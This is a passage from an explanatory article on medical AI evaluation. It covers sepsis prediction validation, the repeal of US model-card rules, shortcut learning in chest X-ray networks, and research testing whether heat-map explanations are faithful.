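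The AUCs are high partly because of how the researchers counted. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The definition of sepsis also matters, since the same scores had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. At Michigan, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to exclude 30% of the sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic considers the early scores unreliable without one.

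Tuttle and colleagues first used one score per stay, taking the highest score from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the entire stay for everyone else. They object to this method because it ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. They therefore also checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by the onset of sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Other hospitals got higher AUCs when they evaluated individual scores, between 0.75 and 0.85 in the study of four health systems, but they had tuned the model and calculated the AUC differently.

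Hospitals can reduce alerts by silencing repeats, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed correct alerts later. A hospital should at least test a silencing rule on its own data before relying on it.

Even a correct alert may come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. At the four health systems, the median warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before patients met that definition.

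According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

One could conclude from this history that clinicians need validation more than explanations. The second version of the model is harder to understand than the first but ranks patients better. The Michigan researchers exposed the first version's weakness without knowing its weights. Explaining a single alert might even have made matters worse. An explanation such as "High score because of a fast pulse and an antibiotic order" could have been faithful to the model, and it would have sounded sensible to the doctor who had just ordered the antibiotics.

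*The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, calls for external validation before proprietary models are widely used. This seems the right priority for a model that raises an alert in nearly a fifth of hospital stays but raises none for two thirds of sepsis cases. Staff could not have learned how many cases it misses from an explanation of a single score.

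But validation isn't enough on its own. The same scores gave AUCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 at Michigan depending on where the researchers stopped counting, and choosing the right stopping point required knowing what the model might be picking up. Each hospital also has to validate the model on its own patients, and do so repeatedly. For the second version to flag 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. Even with a validated model, a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert still needs to know what triggered it, because the cause could be a mistyped temperature.

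For a hospital, the most useful disclosure is probably a list of the model's inputs and a precise definition of what it predicts. Providing these doesn't require a post hoc explanation method, and it makes the model much easier to validate well. Neither a high AUC nor a good explanation can show whether alerts improve survival, and Dutta and colleagues call for further study of the second version's clinical impact.

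### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

For about two years, US rules required developers to disclose some of this information. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health record software, set the requirements in a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). The rule covered "decision support interventions", which include predictive models. Developers had to let certain users see how a tool should be used, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the final rule. The requirement began at the end of 2024 and applied to predictive tools supplied as part of certified software. ONC called the required information an "AI model card".

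The cards were for users of the software, and patients and outside researchers had no right to see them. In early 2026, Dutta and colleagues still had to cite a document on Epic's customer website for the details of the second version.

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the duty after it had applied for about a year. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. A year is a short time to demonstrate utility, and the agency's argument doesn't address what a hospital needs to test a model properly.

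The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the model card requirement. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all disclosure requirements for predictive tools, along with a duty to manage their risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, nondiscrimination laws and, for some tools, Food and Drug Administration rules. A hospital that wants to know whether antibiotics are an input, or how the developer defined sepsis, will have to secure that information in its contract.

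## Chest X-ray models that learned the wrong signal

A list of inputs would have shown hospitals that the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders, but a similar list for a chest X-ray model wouldn't show what the model relies on, because every input is the brightness of a pixel. Some pixels show the lungs, and others may show a metal letter that a technician placed next to the patient. If the letter predicts the label in the training data, a network can learn to use it instead of signs of the disease. Researchers call such a signal a shortcut.

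### From pixels to a score

Most X-ray models are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products.

Suppose a filter has -1 in each cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right column. It passes over a patch with three identical rows of five pixels, whose brightnesses are 20, 20, 20, 90 and 90:

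| Pixel columns under the filter | Sum for each row | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | -20 + 20 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | -20 + 90 = 70 | 210 |
| 3 to 5 | -20 + 90 = 70 | 210 |

This filter gives a high number where the image gets brighter from left to right. Where the image gets darker, the sum is negative, and the network replaces it with 0. The outputs from all positions form a new grid called the filter's feature map. Pooling then shrinks the map, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block.

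Each filter in the next layer takes all the feature maps as input, so with 64 maps a 3-by-3 filter has 576 weights. Each number in a later layer also depends on a larger area of the image. Even without pooling, a number in the second layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels. DenseNet-121, which all three experiments below use, reduces a 224-by-224-pixel X-ray to 7-by-7 maps. It averages each map to get an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and a weighted sum of these is the log-odds of disease.

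A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each patch's list with a weighted average of information from all the patches. It computes the weights from the patches, so they differ from image to image. A marker in the corner can therefore affect how the network represents a patch of lung in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant parts of an image. *CLARiTy* (2025), a vision transformer for chest X-rays, includes steps to suppress the background and favour anatomically plausible regions, because earlier models had used irrelevant cues.

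Older medical software had steps with medical names. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a 1998 mammography program that looked for clusters of at least three bright spots, a sign of calcium deposits, and for lines radiating from one point, a sign of a mass. In a neural network, only the output has a medical name. Training changes the weights to reduce the error, without reserving any filter for fluid or scar tissue. The filter in the example gives the same output for the edge of a rib as for the edge of a metal letter. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, but DeGrave notes that a single unit can be hard to describe in human terms and that a network may have millions of units. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that research into the part of the network that produces the embedding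 is still at an early stage.

### COVID-19 patients from one source, everyone else from another

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined how such groups had assembled their data. Many had taken X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one source and X-rays of patients without it from another.

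DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a public repository that had collected them from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could get a perfect AUC on this dataset just by recognising NIH images. Testing it on held-out images from the same two sources wouldn't reveal this, because a network that detects the source would give the same answers as one that detects COVID-19.

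They therefore built a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 96,270 others, and tested each network on both:

| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and public repository | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over chance. The second lost even more, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected images from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts. But the Spanish images without COVID-19 came from one hospital, while those with COVID-19 came from several hospitals and were taken during a different period.

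A drop in AUC doesn't prove that a network used shortcuts. For instance, journal figures may show more obvious cases than the Spanish X-rays, which were labeled using laboratory tests, and some people who test positive have normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also appeared in nine other network designs, including three created specifically for COVID-19.

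### Altering the images

Heat maps suggested that the networks used text markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they trained networks to alter images with a method called CycleGAN. One network alters X-rays without COVID-19, and a second tries to distinguish the results from real X-rays with COVID-19. Training them against each other makes the altered images more convincing. Another pair of networks learns the opposite change. To discourage unnecessary alterations, the training adds a penalty if an image that goes through both changes doesn't return to its original state.

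The altering networks made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, as a radiologist would expect. But they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably put the altered images in the new class, so the changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. These results don't show how much each change mattered, because the altering networks made them all at once.

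In the second test, the researchers changed one thing at a time. They swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The score of the X-ray without COVID-19 rose from -13.86 to -0.01 in log-odds, which means its estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. The score of the other X-ray fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a chance of almost 99%.

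Any edit might disturb a network, so for comparison they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Only four of these swaps raised the score of the X-ray without COVID-19 by more than the marker had, and none lowered the other X-ray's score by more than the marker had. In another test, they moved the shoulders in an X-ray without COVID-19 to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, and the log-odds rose from -11.24 to -4.77. DeGrave reports that both kinds of edit had similar effects in a random sample of X-rays.

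The edits are stronger evidence than the drop in AUC because they changed the score while the patient's lungs stayed the same. But they can only test shortcuts that someone has thought of, and removing one shortcut may not help. When the researchers cropped the images to the central 75% and retrained the networks, performance on the other dataset didn't improve, perhaps because the networks learned to use other differences between the sources.

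### When a shortcut also works elsewhere

External validation can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. In both of these, a larger share of men than women had COVID-19, and networks of the same design could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher, even on the dataset they weren't trained on. The position of patients with COVID-19 also differed from that of other patients in similar ways in both datasets. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it from several experiments rather than measuring the share directly.

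Better data helped more than cropping. The researchers built a third dataset from X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 at the same Spanish hospitals during the same period. Networks trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the NIH and repository images, compared with 0.70 for those trained on the earlier Spanish dataset, which was about 20 times larger.

### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

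Hospitals differ in how many of their patients have a disease, so a model can use the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease, even when each hospital supplies both sick and healthy patients. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

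A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher than either because it also compares patients from different hospitals. About nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH. Scoring every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

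The network could have done this because the hospital is easy to recognise. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal markers were a strong clue, but covering them wouldn't have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

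To test whether the pneumonia networks exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues put together groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients always had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
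| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, the network scored higher on its own hospitals and mostly did worse elsewhere. A developer who saw only the held-out results from those hospitals would have chosen the network that did worst in Indiana.

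Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are imprecise. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Combining real data from several hospitals isn't necessarily harmful. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on just one of the hospitals reached 0.725 and 0.756. However, the combined network's score of 0.931 on test images from NIH and Mount Sinai was too high an estimate of its performance in Indiana.

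Training and using a model in one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The researchers noticed visible differences between the two sets of images only when they looked through them by hand.

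### Recognising race in an X-ray

A marker or a scanner setting is visible once someone knows to look for it, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can also recognise something in X-rays that radiologists can't. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in several US collections. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also did well on images from other hospitals.

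The researchers tried to find out how the models predicted race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with an AUC of at most 0.61. An XGBoost model that combined these with age and sex reached only 0.64. Removing information about bone density from the X-rays made almost no difference to the image models' performance.

The information about race didn't seem to be in any one part of the image. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided X-rays into nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from others. Whichever square they blanked out, the AUC stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88, although the middle square of the bottom row gave only 0.60. Networks could even predict race from images filtered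 so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

To test whether ordinary diagnostic networks also encode race, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights and replaced the last layer with one trained to predict race. The modified network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The diagnostic network's embedding therefore contains information about race, but this doesn't show that the disease score depends on it, because the original last layer may give it little or no weight.

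The finding may not apply to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart, and its networks predicted age and sex well at other institutions, but not race. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that are more common in some groups. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out the obvious explanations of this kind for X-rays, but the X-ray networks may have used a combination of unrecorded factors.

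If a hospital had underdiagnosed a disease in Black patients, a network trained on its labels could learn to give Black patients lower scores for that disease. External validation might not reveal this, because networks recognise race in images from other hospitals too, and those hospitals may also have underdiagnosed Black patients. A controlled edit isn't possible, because nobody knows which part of the image to change. A hospital can still compare the network's errors between groups, as Amsterdam did with its fraud model, but it needs to know the patients' race and have labels that don't come from the same biased diagnoses.

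### Other ways to find a shortcut

Some shortcuts result from treatment, like the antibiotic orders in the sepsis model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. A network that learns to detect drains will identify patients whom doctors are already treating, and may miss those who still need a diagnosis. Testing it separately on patients without a drain would reveal the problem. More generally, testers can balance the test set so that the disease is equally common with and without the suspected shortcut, and then the shortcut alone can't improve the AUC.

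Developers can also check a dataset before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If one of these networks can tell X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It checks only the properties tested, so a dataset could pass and still contain telltale markers.

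Once developers know about a shortcut, they can train a network to ignore it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction of the X-ray beam, which often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand. Its network did better at outside hospitals than one trained in the usual way. The method wouldn't have worked on the first COVID-19 dataset, where the source and the diagnosis matched perfectly, because a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also have ignored the disease.

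### Larger models and the evidence behind approved devices

Newer models learn from large collections of X-rays and their accompanying reports before being adapted to a particular task, but this doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), which studies one such model, cites earlier tests of several similar models, whose findings about shortcuts were much the same as those for older networks. It also cites a comparison across four public datasets in which no network design performed consistently well when the data source changed. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

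Learning many diagnoses at once may add a new kind of shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025) argues that when two findings often occur together, a model may use one as a substitute for the other. The paper presents a tool that adds a finding to a real X-ray. A tester could, for instance, add fluid around the lungs and see whether the score for an unrelated disease goes up. The results suggest that leading models may use such shortcuts.

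The number of AI medical devices on the market keeps growing. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a commercial guide, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 authorised AI devices on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. MedTech Dive counted more than 1,400 in March and reports that the FDA authorised 331 in 2025, a record for one year.

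There is little public evidence for these devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices cleared by 2023. Information on the manufacturer's test sites was available for only 18.4% of them (median of four sites), the sample size for 46.7% (median of 300), and the demographic make-up of the test group for 4.5%. Six devices had a randomised trial.

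One reason is that about 97% of these devices went through a procedure called 510(k). *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that this procedure requires a new device to be substantially equivalent to an existing one, but doesn't require a prospective test of whether it works in practice. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) also found gaps in testing and concluded that the devices need clinical oversight.

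A radiology department that wants to rule out the kind of failure Zech and colleagues found needs to know whether the test hospitals also supplied training images. If this isn't in the public summary, the department has to ask the manufacturer or test the device on X-rays from its own patients. Missing information doesn't prove that a device relies on shortcuts, and manufacturers may have done tests they didn't publish.

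## Tests of heat maps as explanations of image models

The usual way to explain a single output of an image network is a heat map, a feature attribution drawn as colour over the pixels. On a chest X-ray, a doctor can see at a glance whether the colour falls on a lung or on a metal marker. But nobody knows what actually led the network to its output, so researchers can't check the map against it directly. They test heat maps indirectly, for example by destroying what a network has learned and checking whether its map changes.

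### How programs compute a heat map

The simplest kind of map uses the gradient. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast the network's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

gradient map at pixel i = ∂S/∂x_i

S is the score for one answer, such as the log-odds of pneumonia, and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. The map gives the strongest colour to the pixels where S changes most steeply with x_i.

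The slope can be zero even where the input strongly affected the score. For example, suppose a network has a single input x and computes the score S(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - x). The score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient map leaves the input blank, even though setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up the slopes along a path from a reference image x̄ to the actual image x:

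attribution of pixel i = (x_i - x̄_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x - x̄))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with x = 0 as the reference, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the score. With x = 1 as the reference, the attribution would be 0.

The reference therefore matters as much here as it does for Shapley values, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to this method too. The reference is often a black image. A completely black pixel then always gets a score of 0, because it doesn't differ from the reference. This is a problem when explaining a diagnosis of a collapsed lung, which leaves a dark area on the X-ray.

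Grad-CAM works with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It computes one weight for each feature map and then combines the maps:

α_k = average of ∂S/∂A_k over all cells of feature map A_k

Grad-CAM map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

Suppose a small network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and its score is twice the average of map 1 minus the average of map 2. Raising one cell of map 1 by 1 raises the score by 2/4, so the weight of map 1, α_1, is 0.5. The weight of map 2 is -0.25.

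| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| top right | 0 | 4 | -1 | 0 |
| bottom left | 2 | 8 | -1 | 0 |
| bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The weighted sums add up to 1, the network's score. The Grad-CAM values add up to 3 because the last step replaces negative numbers with 0, so the map doesn't show that two of the four cells counted against the diagnosis.

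Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. DenseNet-121's maps are 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of the X-ray. Enlarging the map to lay it over the X-ray makes the map look more precise than it is.

Two other methods appear in many of the tests. SmoothGrad makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, from the score back to the pixels, and sets negative values to 0 on the way. Its maps have crisp outlines, which makes them look convincing.

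### Maps that barely change when the network is destroyed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and recomputed the heat maps. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should look very different afterwards. The largest network they tested was Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs. They randomised it block by block, from the output to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each step.

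The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did a version of Grad-CAM multiplied by it. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, so a developer would have seen nearly the same picture for a trained network and one with random weights.

Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In its heat map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. Largely the same pixels still had the strongest attributions, but the signs had become random, so a pixel that used to count towards "bird" might now count against it. A heat map that shows only the strength of each attribution hides this change.

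One reason is that Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the pixel's difference from the reference. In a picture of a white digit on black, with a black reference, the background gets 0 whatever the weights are, so the digit shows up in the map. Convolution also contributes. In a network with one small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the pattern of active filter positions around it. This pattern is the same throughout an even area but changes along an edge, so edges stand out even with random weights. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model.

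In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. The gradient maps changed a lot, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, which might look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled.

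### What later work left of the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the first test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so even a good method could produce similar maps for both. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object. For example, one network learned to name the digit in a picture and another learned to name the shape next to it. A good map has to highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Maps from the plain gradient and from guided backpropagation both did this, and they also differed from the maps for a random network. This evidence gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

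Other results from 2018 have held up better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with eight methods, and the maps from all those that leave the gradients unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. For Integrated Gradients, randomizing the last layer alone brought the rank correlation with the original map close to zero.

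So the criticism of guided backpropagation was too strong if it meant that the method's maps never depend on the network. A map's appearance is still a poor guide to its reliability, because on ordinary photographs guided backpropagation produced a convincing map for a network with random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still gives insensitivity to the weights as a reason not to use a method for debugging.

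Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A program that used the network's weights to scatter dots over the image would pass, since different weights would give different dots. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a check to run before using a method, not as a final judgement on it.

In a vision transformer, a marker in the corner of an image can affect how the network represents a patch of lung, so a heat map based on the patches could highlight the lung when the marker was responsible. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a transformer designed to make the role of each patch visible, and applies the 2018 randomisation test to it. The maps from before and after randomisation had a low rank correlation and a somewhat higher correlation between their actual values. This result supports the conclusion that HiT's maps depend on its weights, but not the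 paper's stronger conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

### Maps that show where but not what

Even a heat map that depends on the network may be of little use to a radiologist. One test is to compare the map with the area a radiologist would outline. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that Saporta and colleagues did this in 2022 for seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays. The test covered ten common conditions, and all seven methods consistently did worse than radiologists, according to Ridley in *Solving the 'black box'*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* notes that Grad-CAM came closest to the radiologists. It adds that Arun and colleagues, who tested eight methods on collapsed lungs and pneumonia, also urged caution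 about using heat maps in medicine.

Coarse maps may explain part of the gap. Suppose a radiologist outlines a spot of 16 by 16 pixels, and Grad-CAM highlights the one cell of 32 by 32 pixels that contains it. The map marks the right place, but the overlap is only a quarter of the combined area. That score would understate the usefulness of a map that only needs to direct a doctor's attention.

A more basic problem is that a map can disagree with radiologists' outlines for two reasons. It may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network used something other than the disease. A faithful map of a COVID-19 network that relied on text markers should disagree with the radiologists. Comparing maps with human outlines is therefore a good way to test whether they can locate disease for a doctor, but not whether they are faithful to the network. *Saliency-Bench*, a newer benchmark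 with human annotations for several kinds of image, also treats agreement with human reasoning as a goal, so its scores call for the same caution.

A heat map can also mislead when it matches what a radiologist expects. A network that identifies collapsed lungs by detecting chest drains will often produce a map with colour over the collapsed lung, because the drain is there. The radiologist can't tell from the map whether the network responded to the lung or the drain. Finding out requires another test, such as removing the drain from the image and having the network score it again.

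Measures that don't involve human outlines also have problems. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed chest X-rays bit by bit, starting with the pixels each map ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the network's score recovered. On a summary of the whole recovery curve, where higher is better, a variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735 and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 0.711. Revealing pixels at random scored 0.683, well above Grad-CAM's 0.594. Yet Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused and easier to interpret, and the paper advises caution with the measure. As with the faithfulness measures for credit models, a user has to decide what a map should show before choosing how to score it.

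### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Heat maps would be most valuable if they could reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they can in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by building networks with known defects. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background.

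To check whether a network really used the tag, they ran a test that didn't rely on heat maps. They added the tag to new images that the network had placed in a different group, and counted how many it then placed in the "before puberty" group. They called a network defective if more than 85% of the images changed to that group, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

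| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, defective network: its map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, normal network: its map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image: the maps of the two networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row supports the use of heat maps. When the tag was in the picture, all four methods highlighted it for the network that used it. Guided backpropagation did best, although it had failed the randomisation test.

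The second row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag for a network that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient even scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the defective one (0.71). A developer who sees colour on a tag therefore can't conclude that the network uses the tag.

The last row represents someone who has only untagged images and doesn't know that the tag exists. With guided backpropagation, the defective network's maps looked much like the normal network's and gave no cause for concern. With the other methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar, so the defect did change them. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods wouldn't reveal an unknown signal. The scores alone don't quite prove that, but the conclusion is reasonable, since a hospital normally has one network and no normal one to compare it with. Even if the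 maps looked odd, the untagged images would give no hint that a tag was the cause.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation can expose an unknown signal, and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective. But information that separates defective networks from normal ones in an experiment may still be of little help to a person looking at a single map.

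None of the heat-map methods revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. This may be the more serious limitation in hospitals. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner's traces can be spread over the whole image, like the hospital clues in the pneumonia study, so there may be no single place for a heat map to colour.

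They also asked 200 people to decide whether to recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, while a control group saw only the network's answers. Others saw how much the network depended on concepts such as stripes, or which training images had influenced it most. The researchers warned half the groups that the network might use a misleading signal. The table gives the median rating of the defective network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

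| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| concepts | 3 | 2 |

Heat maps made people more cautious, but a median of 3 indicates hesitation rather than rejection. Only people who saw concept scores and had received a warning tended to reject the defective network. Concept scores require someone to name the suspicious concept in advance, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

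### Clinicians who saw the warning and missed it

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Michigan, is the largest test of what medical staff do with heat maps. It surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 randomly chosen participants received heat maps along with a model's predictions, and the other 231 received only the predictions.

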